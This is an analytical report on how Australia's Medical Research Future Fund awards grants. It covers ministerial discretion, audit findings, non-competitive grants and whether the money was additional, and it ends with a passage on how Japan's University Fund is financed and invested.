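In most NHMRC schemes, researchers propose their own topics and other researchers score them. Murphy and Brett argue that the minister must act on expert advice when awarding these grants. They cite section 51(2) of the NHMRC's Act, under which the minister sets the conditions of a grant "acting on the advice of the CEO". The quoted words concern a grant's conditions, not who receives it, so the protection may be weaker than they suggest. The MRFF's Act has no comparable provision.

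The Australian Research Council (ARC) funds university research outside medicine. Until 2024, experts assessed the applications, the ARC's chief executive recommended which ones to fund, and the education minister made the final decision. Ministers accepted almost every recommendation, but four of them used their veto.

| When | Minister | Grants blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 and 2005 | Brendan Nelson | About 10 |
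| Before October 2018, when a Senate hearing revealed it | Simon Birmingham | 11 in the humanities, worth A$4.2 million |
| December 2020 | Dan Tehan | 5, on national security grounds |
| 24 December 2021 | Stuart Robert | 6 in the humanities and social sciences |

The six projects Robert rejected were about 1% of those the ARC had recommended in that round. He said they were neither value for money nor in the national interest. Researchers objected less to the sums than to a politician overruling expert judgement. Some may also have avoided proposing topics that a minister might dislike, but there is no way to count the applications they didn't write.

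In March 2024 parliament passed the Australian Research Council Amendment (Review Response) Act, and that July a new board took over approving most grants. The education minister still appoints the board and approves money for designated programs, such as large research centres. The minister can also order the board to refuse or end a grant for reasons of security, defence or international relations, and must then notify parliament.

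This reform would change less at the MRFF than it did at the ARC. To block an ARC project, the education minister had to strike it off a recommended list, which left a record and an aggrieved researcher, whereas a health minister can avoid funding a subject by never opening a grant round on it. Officials already approve nearly all MRFF grants, so replacing them with a board would make approvals more independent, but the minister would still choose the topics and who may apply.

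### The case for ministerial choice

The MRFF spends public money, and voters can remove a government but not a panel of peer reviewers. Section 57A also requires the health minister to report to parliament on the grants made under each set of Priorities. The first report arrived in September 2019, ten months after the 2016–2018 Priorities had expired, so the earliest grants it covered could have been nearly three years old. Details of individual grants appear online much sooner. The minister has most freedom in choosing topics and deciding who is invited to apply, but neither record has to cover the topics passed over or the applicants not invited. Parliament also cannot disallow the minister's orders to release money.

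A better argument is that researchers don't propose everything patients need. They tend to apply for work that suits their skills and that reviewers are likely to reward, whereas a minister can open a funding round on a neglected disease or on care in country towns. This justifies letting the minister choose topics but not recipients, because anyone qualified could apply once the topic is set. Officials sometimes invite only one organisation to apply because they believe no other has the expertise. They may be right, but a short public notice asking whether anyone else could do the work would test that belief with little effort.

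It is also unclear how well ministers have met neglected needs. Of 33 submissions to the Australian National Audit Office, 16 included complaints that the fund had neglected diseases that cause a great deal of disability, such as asthma and psychiatric disorders. This is weak evidence, since people who write submissions often want more money for their own field.

Speed matters most in an emergency. The competitive rounds that the auditors sampled gave applicants an average of 51 days to apply, followed by scoring and contracts. The health department cited urgent needs such as COVID-19 as one reason for inviting a single applicant. By mid-2021 the MRFF had awarded 53 grants worth A$69 million in response to the pandemic, about 4% of the value of all its grants. An exception for declared emergencies, with a spending limit, could have covered all 53 grants without giving ministers the same freedom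 in ordinary years.

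## Has politics shaped the Australian fund's grants?

The health minister can choose topics and invite applicants, so a minister could use the MRFF for political ends, but that doesn't show that any has. Critics have accused the government of awarding grants without competition, timing announcements for elections, keeping details from the public, and steering money to favoured seats or friends. They often make these charges together, but there is good evidence only for the first three, and the fourth would be the most serious.

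Most of the accusations concern Greg Hunt, the Liberal health minister from 2017 until his government lost office in May 2022.

### The announcements of early 2019

Australia held a federal election in May 2019. On 20 March, Times Higher Education's *Australian pre-election spending splurge sparks political interference fears* (2019) reported that the government had promised almost A$1.4 billion from the MRFF over three years and had announced more than half of it since the start of February. The tally came from an independent website that tried to track the fund's spending.

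The fund's rapid growth explains a little of this. The government planned to roughly double the grants each year. If its promises had also doubled each year, 57% of the three-year total would have come in the third year, and less than a tenth in seven ordinary weeks of that year. Instead, the government announced more than half of the total in about seven weeks. An unnamed biomedical researcher told Times Higher Education that announcements had moved "way ahead" of the spending timetable because the government wanted good news to publicise and little left for Labor to hand out.

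In the companion article *Suspicion around medical research funding abounds, as hype trumps disclosure*, Ross (2019) counted another A$580 million of announcements in the month after 19 February, but warned that it was very hard to separate firm grants from vague intentions, or new money from money the government had already announced. The true total of new promises may therefore be smaller. Even so, announcing the same money again just before an election also suggests that the government was seeking publicity.

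Hunt made more promises the day before the vote. Campus Morning Mail's *Even before it was re-elected Greg Hunt was announcing MRFF grants* lists ten, each worth around A$1 million, including epilepsy research at the Florey Institute and genome editing at the Walter and Eliza Hall Institute. He announced them on Liberal Party letterhead and made them conditional on re-election. This respected the caretaker conventions, under which Australian governments avoid major new commitments during a campaign. But it is hard to see why the money should have depended on the election result if the projects had already won a competition, and if they hadn't, a party was promising public money to named recipients without one.

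When a grant is announced is weak evidence of its merit, because a minister can hold back the winners of a fair competition until a convenient week. The more practical worry in 2019 was that the government was tying up future money, since many of its promises ran for ten years. Labor lost that election, so nobody could check this until the party won the next one.

In August 2022, officials told Mark Butler, the incoming health minister, that he could redirect about A$5.3 billion of the A$6.3 billion in the previous government's ten-year plan, because that money was not yet committed to a grant agreement or advertised round. Their brief appears in the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *FOI 4644 briefings related to Medical Research Future Fund* (2023), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law. In Butler's first year, only A$126 million of the A$650 million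 was unallocated, and officials were already preparing rounds that could use most of that.

### The 2021 audit

The Australian National Audit Office examined a sample of 69 of the 482 grants that the health department had awarded under 46 grant opportunities by December 2020. It also read the department's records, interviewed departmental staff and two members of the Advisory Board, and considered 33 submissions from universities, research institutes, industry bodies, advocacy groups and individual researchers.

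They concluded that the department's management was "largely effective". Its processes gave adequate assurance that assessors had judged applications against the published criteria and that the grants were value for money. Some of the faults they found had no obvious link to politics. For example, the department awarded three grants to two local health districts in New South Wales that may not have been eligible, and sent one of the grants through the University of Sydney to reduce the legal risk.

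The auditors were less satisfied with the 10-year Plan, which then committed A$5.1 billion. When officials proposed new initiatives, they told the government which of the Advisory Board's Priorities each would support. But they couldn't show the auditors how they had designed the Plan, and the auditors found no direct relationship between its initiatives and the Board's Strategy or Priorities. The Plan also incorporated programs that ministers had already announced, and some of the early initiatives were in effect grants to particular organisations.

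Because the record was missing, the department couldn't show that expert advice had shaped the Plan, the largest spending decision in the fund's history. That doesn't prove that politicians designed the Plan around their own preferences.

The Advisory Board was also poorly placed to give advice. The department warned Hunt in November 2020 that the appointed members' terms would end in February 2021, and he agreed to a process for filling the places by March. The places were still empty when the auditors reported. Work on the next five-year Strategy hadn't begun, although the first dated from November 2016 and was about to expire. The Act also lets the minister ask the Board for advice on other matters, but no minister had ever done so.

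The audit's finding of "largely effective" is good evidence about how applications were scored, but much weaker evidence about why ministers opened one round instead of another. People on both sides have read too much into the audit. The auditors mainly tested whether officials had followed the rules, and the rules let a minister choose the topics and approve an invitation to a single applicant. Officials can therefore follow the rules while carrying out a politically motivated choice.

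### Late and missing disclosures

In March 2019 Ross reported that the government had not met two disclosure requirements in the Act. It had not given parliament a full list of grants, which it must do every two years, or published details online each time it drew money from the fund. The health department had released a list of recipients up to 19 February, but left out when each grant was made, how long it would last, and which grants officials were still negotiating. Researchers were used to the NHMRC publishing detailed information on a thousand or more grants every year.

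The failure to publish details online is the clearer breach, because the report to parliament is due only "as soon as practicable" after a set of Priorities expires, and the first set had expired just four months earlier. The first report took ten months, and the next two, which arrived in June 2021 and May 2023, took about six or seven months each.

The department has improved more at publishing individual grants. In 2020–21 it published details of 83% of them within the required 21 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

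The auditors also found that the public couldn't check the interests of the fund's advisers, many of whom were researchers or represented organisations that might apply for the money. In December 2019 the department said it would publish a register of interests for members of the Advisory Board and the expert panels that guide the research missions, but by mid-2021 it hadn't. It updated its internal registers irregularly, and some members had declared many interests while others had declared none. The Advisory Board met fourteen times between May 2016 and October 2020 but published summaries of only two meetings.

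Scoring had better safeguards. The NHMRC told the auditors that it kept members of a mission's expert panel off the committees assessing applications to that mission, and tried to keep applicants off the committee for their own round. A researcher would therefore have found it easier to influence the choice of topic than a score. I found no sign in the auditors' account that anyone had abused this, but outsiders had no register they could use to check.

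Rex Patrick, a former independent senator, wants the department to release far more information about its grants. In *A sickening thought*, Patrick (2022) describes trying to find out why Vaxine, a South Australian company, lost a COVID-19 vaccine grant to the University of Queensland. The university abandoned its vaccine in December 2020 after trial participants returned false positive HIV tests. The assessors had to decide before the trial, so that outcome doesn't show that they chose badly. Patrick's comparison with the US National Institutes of Health is more persuasive. That agency generally releases funded applications and progress reports on request, whereas the Australian department refused to release the university's application or the assessment of it.

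### Grants without competition

Officials and critics have quoted very different figures for the share of MRFF money awarded without competition. In March 2019 the health department told Times Higher Education that about 82% of funding so far had gone through "open and contestable grant opportunities". Ross pointed out that the other 18% was well above the 10% target in one of the fund's discussion papers.

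The department later told a Senate committee that around 90% of grants had followed a competition. The Australian National Audit Office accepted this, but added that only 64% of grant opportunities up to June 2021 had been competitive. Both figures can be right because a competitive opportunity usually has several winners, while a non-competitive one often has a single recipient. Of 142 grant opportunities, 91 were competitive. If those 91 produced 90% of the 670 grants, they averaged between six and seven grants each, and the other 51 averaged little more than one.

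The department's labels also made the fund look more competitive than it was. On its website it classed 39 of the 46 opportunities in the auditors' sample as competitive or "competitive pre-qualified". But it had offered four of the five pre-qualified opportunities to a single organisation. According to the guidelines for each round, only 32 of the 46 were competitive.

None of these counts gives the share of money awarded without competition after 2019. The best-known estimate comes from two newspapers, *The Age* and the *Sydney Morning Herald*. The Australian Department of Health and Aged Care lists their articles as appearing on 16 and 17 July 2023, though some accounts date the investigation to 2022. One headline referred to "captain's picks", an Australian phrase for a leader's personal choices. *The Coalition’s ‘unusual’ $20 billion research fund*, an episode of the newspapers' podcast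 The Morning Edition, puts the total at half a billion dollars and reports that some of it went to charities that had lobbied the government.

The podcast's summary doesn't give the period covered or specify whether the total includes pre-qualified grants and money promised for later years. If the newspapers counted the same grants as the auditors, which totalled A$1.78 billion by June 2021, about 28% of the money was awarded without competition. If they also counted later grants, the share was lower.

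If 28% of the money was awarded without competition, the department's figure of 90% of grants awarded competitively could still be correct. The non-competitive grants would then have averaged about A$7.5 million each and the competitive ones about A$2.1 million. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the 90% figure is a poor guide to where the money went. Patrick wrote in 2022, without giving a source, that about 25% of grants had no competition.

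The figures improved after the change of government. The Australian Department of Health's *MRFF Report 2022-2024* (2025) records 578 grants worth A$1.38 billion between November 2022 and November 2024, all awarded through "open or targeted competitive processes".

| Period | Competitive share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| To March 2019 | 82% | Funding |
| To December 2020, website labels | 85% | Grant opportunities in the audit sample |
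| To December 2020, round guidelines | 70% | Grant opportunities in the audit sample |
| To June 2021 | About 90% | Number of grants |
| To June 2021 | 64% | All grant opportunities |
| November 2022 to November 2024 | 100% | New grants, including rounds restricted to certain institutions |

The last row is the strongest evidence that practice has changed, though it comes from the department itself and covers only two years. The 2026 Budget named two recipients before opening the rest of a program to competition, which suggests that ministers haven't given up the older method.

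### Were the non-competitive grants bad choices?

A grant awarded without competition can still pay for good research. One of Ross's sources said none of the funding was "whacky" and many of Hunt's personal choices were "pretty good picks", such as support for research centres that had not received money before. Other choices had emotional appeal, including work on rare childhood cancers and A$500,000 to match Rotary clubs' fundraising for a malaria vaccine. Ross thought anyone would find it hard to oppose such causes, even where the money might do more good elsewhere.

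Vlado Perkovic, then president of the Association of Australian Medical Research Institutes, wanted the government to award grants through competition as much as possible but accepted that an emerging disease might need a faster response. The institutes he represented were among the fund's main beneficiaries, so they had reason to defend it and to want fair access to it.

The auditors observed that a competition could help to avoid bias, or the perception of it, even where the department thought that few organisations had the right skills. None of their three formal recommendations asked for fewer non-competitive grants, so Education Career's *Call for MRFF openness* slightly overstates their position when it reports that they called for a reduction. Officials had warned the minister that researchers might see non-competitive grants as favouring some organisations.

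The Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's main defence is that ministers hardly ever approved grants themselves. It says Hunt directly approved seven, all from a mental health research mission in 2018, and officials approved the rest. By August 2023, no minister had approved an MRFF grant that officials had recommended rejecting.

This is good evidence that ministers weren't overruling the scores, but weaker evidence about non-competitive grants, where the important decision comes before scoring. Once the minister has agreed to invite one organisation, officials assess only its proposal, and they can honestly recommend it without knowing whether a rival would have done better. The academic journal *Minerva* published a critique of politicians' new role in grant assessment, but at the MRFF their influence seems to have been greatest before assessment began.

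Many researchers thought the former minister had too much say over the money. An article in The Conversation in July 2023 described a "widespread consensus" on this. Researchers know the system well, but many of them also compete for its grants. Of the 33 submissions to the auditors, 19 said it was unclear how the government selected grant opportunities, and seven said this created a perception of bias.

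### Favoured seats and friends

There is no proof that a government steered grants towards seats it wanted to win. Proof would require comparing where the money went with where the marginal seats were, and allowing for where the good applicants were. The Australian National Audit Office did not break the grants down by electorate, and none of the critics discussed here offers such a comparison.

Political bias in the grants would also be hard to detect. By June 2021 the fund had paid 78 institutions, and 13 of them had received 72% of all the grants. More than half the money goes to the Group of Eight, Australia's large research-intensive universities, according to Education Career. These universities have big medical faculties and would probably do well under any system. Their main campuses are in a few electorates, while their staff and the patients they hope to help are spread over many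 more, so a map of grant addresses would mostly show where Australia does its medical research.

A minister looking for votes might care more about which disease a grant targets than where the money is spent. Families affected by a childhood cancer live all over the country, and a grant to a well-known charity can win goodwill nationally. An analysis of grants by electorate could miss this kind of political influence.

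The claim about friends rests mainly on the newspapers' finding that some recipients had lobbied the government. Lobbying is legal and common, and a charity may lobby because it has a strong project. The finding would be stronger evidence if the newspapers had compared the recipients with similar charities that lobbied without success or never lobbied. In 2019 King, then Labor's health spokesperson, said that Australians deserved to know the money was not going to "the loudest lobbyists or Liberal mates". That was a fair demand from a political opponent, but it wasn't evidence that friends had received any money.

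The researcher who spoke to Times Higher Education in 2019 said that the coming election had "greatly assisted" lobbyists seeking money for individual institutions. This is perhaps the most direct testimony that electoral politics affected who received grants, as well as when the government announced them. But it comes from one anonymous person and identifies no particular grant.

### The reforms after 2022

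The new Labor government received several proposals from researchers. In one, the Association of Australian Medical Research Institutes proposed that the NHMRC's chief executive oversee both the MRFF and the NHMRC's own grants, and that a new strategic committee take over the Advisory Board's work. In January 2023 the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care advised Butler that the proposal relied on a "contestable" view of the problem and reflected the interests of some academic researchers but not those of industry or patients. The department also had a stake in the decision, because the plan would have taken a large program away from it.

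In May 2023 the government published a discussion paper on aligning the two funders. The Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury summarise its three options:

- The department and the NHMRC would keep running separate programs, with a new body to coordinate them.
- The NHMRC would run both programs but keep them distinct.
- The NHMRC would merge them into one grant program, paid for partly by the MRFF's investment returns.

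Both options that gave the NHMRC control had support, but people worried that a merger would weaken the MRFF's focus on chosen priorities, or that total funding would shrink over time. Some doubted that the NHMRC had the staff to handle commercial projects. The government set up four joint advisory committees and started work on a national strategy, a response closest to the first and mildest option.

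The Australian Academy of Science's *Australian scientists back new health and medical funding reforms* (2024) welcomed a May 2024 decision to deliver the MRFF's research missions through the NHMRC. This gives an experienced research funder a larger part in running the missions, but it does not necessarily give the NHMRC any say over which diseases get one.

Labor also continued to announce large sums. The same package was worth A$1.89 billion, including A$1.4 billion for the MRFF, according to Lab Online's *Govt announces $1.89bn package for health and medical research* (2024). The money was to continue existing programs and pay for some new priorities. Since the 10-year Plan kept the fund's payout at A$650 million a year, the announcement was mostly about how to divide money researchers already expected.

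### Attempts to limit the minister

In response to the newspaper articles of July 2023, Ryan and other members of parliament wrote within a week to Butler and the finance minister, proposing changes to the Act. They wanted to make it unlawful for a minister to award a grant that failed published merit criteria. They also wanted the minister to report to parliament every quarter on any grant whose administration departed from the department's advice, and the department to publish regular accounts of the spending.

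The Australian Department of Health and Aged Care briefed Butler for a meeting with Ryan, arguing that existing rules already covered much of this. General grant rules require published criteria and written advice, and the department posts every MRFF grant online with how it was selected. The department listed the purpose of the meeting as discussing the letter, and the desired outcome as noting that the fund's governance was "largely effective".

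Its brief was inconsistent about who must be told when a minister approves a grant that officials want to reject. The detailed response correctly said that the rules require an annual report to the finance minister, but the suggested talking points described this as reporting to parliament. The difference matters because the finance minister is a cabinet colleague, and Ryan's proposal was meant to put such decisions in front of the government's opponents.

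The proposals would also have missed some of the problem, because a minister who invites one well-qualified applicant can satisfy every merit criterion and follow the department's advice. Ryan's amendments would have worked best against a minister who overruled assessors, which the department said had never happened.

The statutory review of December 2024 didn't recommend any new limit on the minister's choice of grants. Instead, the Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury proposed extending the Strategy from five years to six and the Priorities from two to three, mainly to spare researchers from constant consultation. The same expert guidance would then apply for longer, but the government would be no more bound to follow it.

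More administrative change may follow. The May 2026 Budget gave the NHMRC A$24.3 million to strengthen its operations and study whether to set up a Research Grant Hub, according to Hawker Britton's *National Health and Medical Research Strategy 2026-2036* (2026). The Advisory Board has been preparing a Strategy for 2026 to 2031. Neither the Budget funding nor the Advisory Board's work changes the minister's legal power.

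### The arthritis mission

In June 2026, four years after the change of government, the Prime Minister and the health minister announced an MRFF research mission on arthritis. Choosing a mission's subject is one of the most important decisions about the fund, and politicians could still announce that choice themselves. The Act did not require them to get the Advisory Board's agreement first.

The choice of arthritis is easy to defend, because several submissions to the auditors in 2021 had named musculoskeletal diseases, which include arthritis, among the disabling conditions that the fund had neglected. A minister who responds to such complaints is doing what supporters of ministerial choice hope for. But arthritis is also very common, so a mission on it is likely to be popular with voters, and we can't tell from the announcement alone which consideration mattered more.

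How the government selects the recipients will be more revealing. If it opens the mission's rounds to any qualified team and leaves the scoring to independent assessors, politicians will have chosen the disease but not the researchers. The department's figures for 2022 to 2024 suggest that this is now the usual practice. But the practice depends on the minister's restraint, and a later minister could resume inviting single applicants without a change in the law.

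## Did the Australian fund add to research money or replace it?

A grant from the MRFF adds to Australian research only if the government would not have paid for similar work anyway. Economists use the term "additionality" for the extent to which new money adds to existing funding instead of replacing it. If a government pays out A$650 million a year from an endowment and lets its older research budgets shrink by the same amount, researchers as a group have no more money than before.

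Replacement is hard to detect because it can happen without a budget cut. A finance minister who would have raised the NHMRC's budget by 5% can raise it by 2% instead, on the grounds that medical research now has its own fund. Every estimate therefore rests on a guess about how much ministers would have given the NHMRC without the MRFF.

Section 62 of the Act required a review to consider whether MRFF grants had complemented and enhanced other federal funding for medical research, and whether they had otherwise affected the total amount of that funding. In December 2024 the Department of Finance and the Department of the Treasury answered yes to the first question. They made no formal finding on the second, but reported that federal funding for medical research and innovation had risen from A$950 million in 2016–17 to A$1.6 billion in 2021–22. These departments also advise ministers on the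 budgets in question, so they were not disinterested. The Act doesn't require another review, though the departments recommended one at least every ten years.

### What happened to the other money

The A$1.6 billion appears to include the MRFF's own grants, which grew from A$18 million to A$627 million over those five years. That growth accounts for nearly all of the increase. We have to subtract the fund's grants from the total to see whether they replaced other research money.

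The table does this and extends the comparison by two years, using the Medical Research Future Fund's *Financial assistance to support the Australian Medical Research and Innovation Priorities 2022-2024* (2025). The last column adjusts for inflation using the Australian Bureau of Statistics' consumer price index, which was about 11% higher in 2021–22 than in 2016–17 and about 24% higher in 2023–24.

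| Financial year | MRFF grants (A$m) | Other federal medical research money (A$m) | Other money in 2016–17 prices (A$m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 18 | about 930 | about 930 |
| 2021–22 | 627 | about 970 | about 870 |
| 2022–23 | 650 | 1,067 | about 890 |
| 2023–24 | 650 | 1,053 | about 850 |

Federal funding for medical research outside the MRFF rose by about 13% in dollars over seven years but fell by about 9% after inflation. Including the MRFF, the total still grew by more than 40% after inflation.

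The first two rows are approximate because they come from rounded totals. The 2021–22 row also assumes that the total counts that year's budget top-up as MRFF money. The two departments also give a higher figure for MRFF grants in 2016–17, A$61 million. With that figure, the other money would have started at about A$890 million, and its real decline would have been about half as large.

Most of the other money goes to the NHMRC, whose funding rose 5%, slightly more than inflation, from A$898 million in 2022–23 to an estimated A$946 million in 2023–24. The drop in the table's last row came from smaller programs, including a venture capital scheme for biomedical companies.

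The NHMRC's own accounts, which record lower totals than the budget tables, show grants of A$844.5 million in 2022–23 and A$892.4 million in 2023–24. The NHMRC's *Annual Report 2024–25* puts spending on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health research at A$78.5 million, or 8.3% of the agency's grant spending, which implies total grants of about A$946 million that year. Grants therefore grew by about 12% in two years, while prices rose by 7%.

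The NHMRC's "years of real decline", as Research Australia's *Federal Budget health and medical research and innovation gets budget lift* calls them, seem to have come before this recent growth, but the decline may return. According to Lab Online's *Does the 2025–26 Budget do enough for science?*, the research institutes' association pointed out that the 2025–26 Budget gave the NHMRC less than the previous Budget had forecast. Research Australia expects NHMRC funding to grow more slowly than prices again.

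### What the budget might have been

Estimates of how much MRFF money replaced other funding depend on how that funding would have changed without the MRFF. The next table uses three assumptions, all starting from A$932 million in 2016–17. The third assumes that other funding would have grown at the same rate as Australia's economy, which grew about 52% in dollar terms by 2023–24.

| Without the MRFF, other money would have | Other money expected in 2023–24 (A$m) | Share of the MRFF's A$650m that replaced it |
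|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the same number of dollars | 932 | None |
| Kept up with prices | about 1,160 | About 16% |
| Kept up with the economy | about 1,415 | About 55% |

With the lower starting figure of A$890 million, the last two shares fall to about 8% and 46%.

The best support for the first row comes from the Australian Research Council (ARC), which funds research outside medicine and has no endowment. Its Discovery program spent A$527 million in 2015–16, and the 2016 Budget planned A$521 million for 2019–20, according to Research Australia (2016). If ministers planned to hold down spending on a program that had no fund to replace it, they might well have held down the NHMRC's funding too, even without the Medical Research Future Fund.

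The NHMRC's longer history suggests the opposite. The NHMRC's *Building Capacity and Broadening Capability* (2026) reports that its grants grew from A$307 million in 1990 to A$838 million in 2022 in constant prices, or about 3.2% a year. Growth at that rate from 2016–17 would have produced a figure close to the one in the third row. But much of the increase followed two government reform packages in the early 2000s, and there is no particular reason to expect that a third would have followed.

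Federal spending on all research and development has also roughly kept up with the economy, at 0.54% of GDP in 2016–17 and 0.53% in 2025–26, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *What can 2025-26 SRI Budget Tables tell us about Australian Government investments*. Medical research grants grew faster than the economy over much of that time, so other kinds of research support must have grown more slowly. The MRFF could therefore have added to medical research partly at the expense of other science, which section 62 didn't require the reviewers to consider.

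Starting the comparison in 2016–17 may also hide some replacement, because the government announced the MRFF in 2014 and could have begun holding back other budgets before the first grant. A wider measure, covering a full decade, avoids this problem. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) estimates that Australia spent A$7.6 billion on health and medical research in 2023–24, including money from state governments and private sources. Spending had grown by an average of 1.4% a year after inflation over the previous decade, or roughly A$1 billion in total. Without the MRFF's A$650 million, it would still have grown by about 5% over the ten years, whereas we would expect a fall if the fund had simply replaced existing money.

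Campus Morning Mail's *Since it got going in 2016-2017 the MRFF has made $1.9bn* described the grants as "not money nicked from another agency". That is roughly true of the yearly research budgets but not of the capital, most of which came from savings elsewhere in health. The evidence suggests that most of the money was additional, unless we assume that the NHMRC's budget would otherwise have grown as fast as the economy. I think that assumption is too generous to past governments, given how they treated the ARC.

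The fund may also have moved money between diseases. Between 2016 and 2025 the NHMRC's yearly spending on cardiovascular research fell by A$27 million, from A$115 million to A$88 million. The MRFF opened a cardiovascular mission in 2019–20 and has usually paid out about A$24 million a year through it, close to the amount of that fall. NHMRC applicants mostly choose their own topics, so heart researchers may have taken their projects to the new fund and left more NHMRC money for other fields. But NHMRC spending on mental health rose by A$28 million while the MRFF was running a mental health mission, so the cardiovascular figures could be a coincidence.

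The MRFF and NHMRC now publish a joint report, but it covers only grants that started between July 2021 and June 2025. The MRFF was already paying out more than A$600 million a year by then, so the report can't show what happened to NHMRC funding as the MRFF grew.

### What the frozen payout has lost

MRFF grants first reached A$650 million in 2022–23, according to the Department of Finance and Department of the Treasury. Some campaigners date the freeze earlier. Science in Australia Gender Equity's *Federal Budget summary* dates it to 2018–19, when the MRFF paid little more than A$200 million. The confusion may come from the first 10-year Plan, which began that year. Counting from 2018–19 roughly triples the apparent loss to inflation.

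Consumer prices rose by about 6.7% between 2022–23 and 2024–25, so A$650 million bought about as much as A$609 million had two years earlier. If prices rose by another 3% in 2025–26, the payout has lost about 9% of its buying power, or A$59 million a year in 2022–23 prices.

To keep up, the government would have had to pay about A$677 million in 2023–24, A$694 million in 2024–25 and A$715 million in 2025–26. That would have cost an extra A$136 million over the three years, about a seventh of the permitted spending the government left unused. The increase to A$1 billion promised for 2030–31 should more than make up the shortfall, if it happens on time.

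### More money, but lower success rates

Grants have not become easier to win. In 2025, 12.1% of applications to the NHMRC's competitive schemes succeeded, the lowest rate in at least 13 years, according to Times Higher Education. For Ideas Grants, the NHMRC's second-largest scheme, the rate was 8.1%. A researcher with average chances would have to apply about eight times to have an even chance of winning an Ideas Grant, compared with three times at the MRFF, where about 21% of applications succeed. Huntington complains that senior scientists spend time on failed applications when they could be training younger colleagues.

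This doesn't show that the MRFF replaced NHMRC money, because the NHMRC's success rate was falling before the fund existed and has other causes. The rate fell from 25.9% in 2010 to 14.6% in 2022, according to the NHMRC. The average grant more than doubled after inflation between 1990 and 2022, from A$0.62 million to A$1.38 million, so the same budget now supports fewer projects. The number of lead researchers the NHMRC funded fell from 1,143 in 2011 to 564 in 2022. The share of grants going to early-career researchers fell from 37% in 2000 to 24% in 2022.

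Winning a grant also costs the winner's employer money. The research institutes' association estimates that every dollar institutes spend directly on research brings at least 63 cents of indirect costs, such as administration. The two departments acknowledged that no funding mechanism covers these costs for MRFF grants. At that rate, A$650 million of grants leaves universities and institutes to find about A$410 million a year from other sources, and raising the grants to A$1 billion would add another A$220 million. The association wants the government to pay these costs, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but even at half the rate they would exceed A$200 million a year. An institute that covers them from donations may have to drop other research, in which case the grant would increase total research by less than its full value.

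### What the grants have achieved

In 2021 the national auditors found that the health department lacked adequate measures of the MRFF's performance. The department has since developed indicators, and between March and May 2024 it surveyed 1,328 grant recipients, of whom 1,002 replied. Respondents reported at least 744 clinical trials and 7,527 research staff. They had also attracted A$787 million from funding partners and A$949 million in new funding. Some of this could be additional money that the MRFF drew in, but a university or company that contributed to one trial might otherwise have paid for another.

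Only about 140 of the projects (14%) had finished. Of these, 42% had contributed to health policy or clinical guidelines, 35% had changed the education of health professionals, and 10% had led to a patent application or approval. The two departments mistakenly applied the 42% and 35% figures to all MRFF projects, which makes those results look about seven times as common as they were. The recipients also judged their own success, and might have achieved some of it with money from elsewhere.

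Outside evaluators of particular programs judged the MRFF's clinical trials to be at least as well designed as those of other Australian and foreign funders. They also found that the fund had become a dominant source of money for rare cancer trials. A review of 19 brain cancer grants, worth A$30.6 million including partners' contributions, found that the extra money had drawn cancer researchers into the field but had done little to bring in industry. In genomics, much of the research had yet to reach patients or the market.

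The rare cancer finding is some of the better evidence that the MRFF added to research money, since the evaluators thought other funders might not have paid for those trials, but it is still a judgement about what others would have done. A stronger test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, because the two groups should be similar in most other ways. If the winners later ran more trials or changed more guidelines, the grant would be the most likely reason. If the unsuccessful applicants did nearly as well using money from elsewhere, the MRFF would have added less than its totals suggest. Assessment committees already score the applications, so the department has much of the information it would need for this comparison.

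## How is Japan's ¥10 trillion fund financed and invested?

Japan's government created the University Fund because the country's research had fallen in world rankings, and ministers thought too little funding was part of the reason. In 1997–1999 Japan ranked fourth in the world for papers among the 10% most cited. By 2017–2019 it ranked tenth, while China had risen from thirteenth to first.

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) points out that leading American and British universities can spend the income from large endowments on laboratories and young researchers. Harvard had about ¥4.5 trillion in 2019 and Oxford ¥820 billion. In 2020 Keio University had ¥87 billion and the University of Tokyo ¥19 billion, less than a two-hundredth of Harvard's. These gaps don't prove that endowments explain the rankings, since Germany came fourth and Italy fifth in 2017–2019 without university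 endowments on the American scale.

The cabinet decided in December 2020 to build one national endowment rather than wait for each university to build its own. Experts advising the government's science council estimated that world-class universities would need about ¥300 billion a year in constant prices. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) began investing the fund in March 2022. The government still hopes that universities will eventually run their own endowments, using this one as a model.

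### Where the ¥10 trillion came from

The government contributed ¥1,111.1 billion in capital from two supplementary budgets. JST borrowed the other ¥8,888.9 billion from the fiscal loan funds, which the Ministry of Finance raises by selling government bonds and lends to public bodies. The government's capital therefore made up about 11% of the fund at the start, and a slightly larger percentage fall in the value of its investments would have left the fund owing more than it owned.

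JST took out the first loan, of ¥4 trillion, in March 2022 at 0.05% interest. It borrowed the rest in six loans between October 2022 and March 2023, at rates from 0.08% to 0.30%. It also sells its own bonds, but owed only ¥40 billion on them in March 2026.

Each loan lasts 40 years. JST pays only interest for the first 20 and repays the principal in equal instalments over the next 20, according to JST's *財政制度等審議会 財政投融資分科会 説明資料（大学ファンド）* (2022), a presentation to a finance ministry panel. The slides give fiscal 2042 as the date of the first repayment, but later documents give fiscal 2041. Both may be right, because the first loan's interest-only period ends in March 2042, the last month of fiscal 2041, and the other loans' interest-only periods end during fiscal 2042.

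The interest rates are not fixed for the 40 years. The Ministry of Finance resets them every five.

### The target and the risk limit

Japan's education minister sets the fund's investment rules in basic guidelines from the education and science ministry (MEXT), *助成資金運用が長期的な観点から安全かつ効率的に行われるようにするための基本的な指針* (2026). After costs, the fund must aim to earn at least 3% a year plus inflation. The 3%, or ¥300 billion a year on ¥10 trillion, is meant for grants. The rest is meant to stay in the fund so that its capital keeps up with prices.

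For fiscal 2026 the ministry puts inflation at 1.99%, the average over the next 25 years in the government's high-growth forecasts. The full target is therefore 4.99%, or about ¥610 billion a year on the ¥12.25 trillion the fund held in March 2026. The target does not apply yet, and JST has until March 2032 to finish building its long-term portfolio. Until then, JST's yearly evaluation of its own investing also considers how well the transition is going.

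The government limits the fund's risk with a reference portfolio, a hypothetical mix of 65% global shares and 35% global government bonds. The ministry calculates the standard deviation of the mix's returns from the past 30 years of monthly data (25 years until a revision in July 2026), and this is the most risk JST may take. JST doesn't have to hold the same mix. Within the risk limit, it must choose the investments it expects to earn the most, which can include private companies, property and infrastructure.

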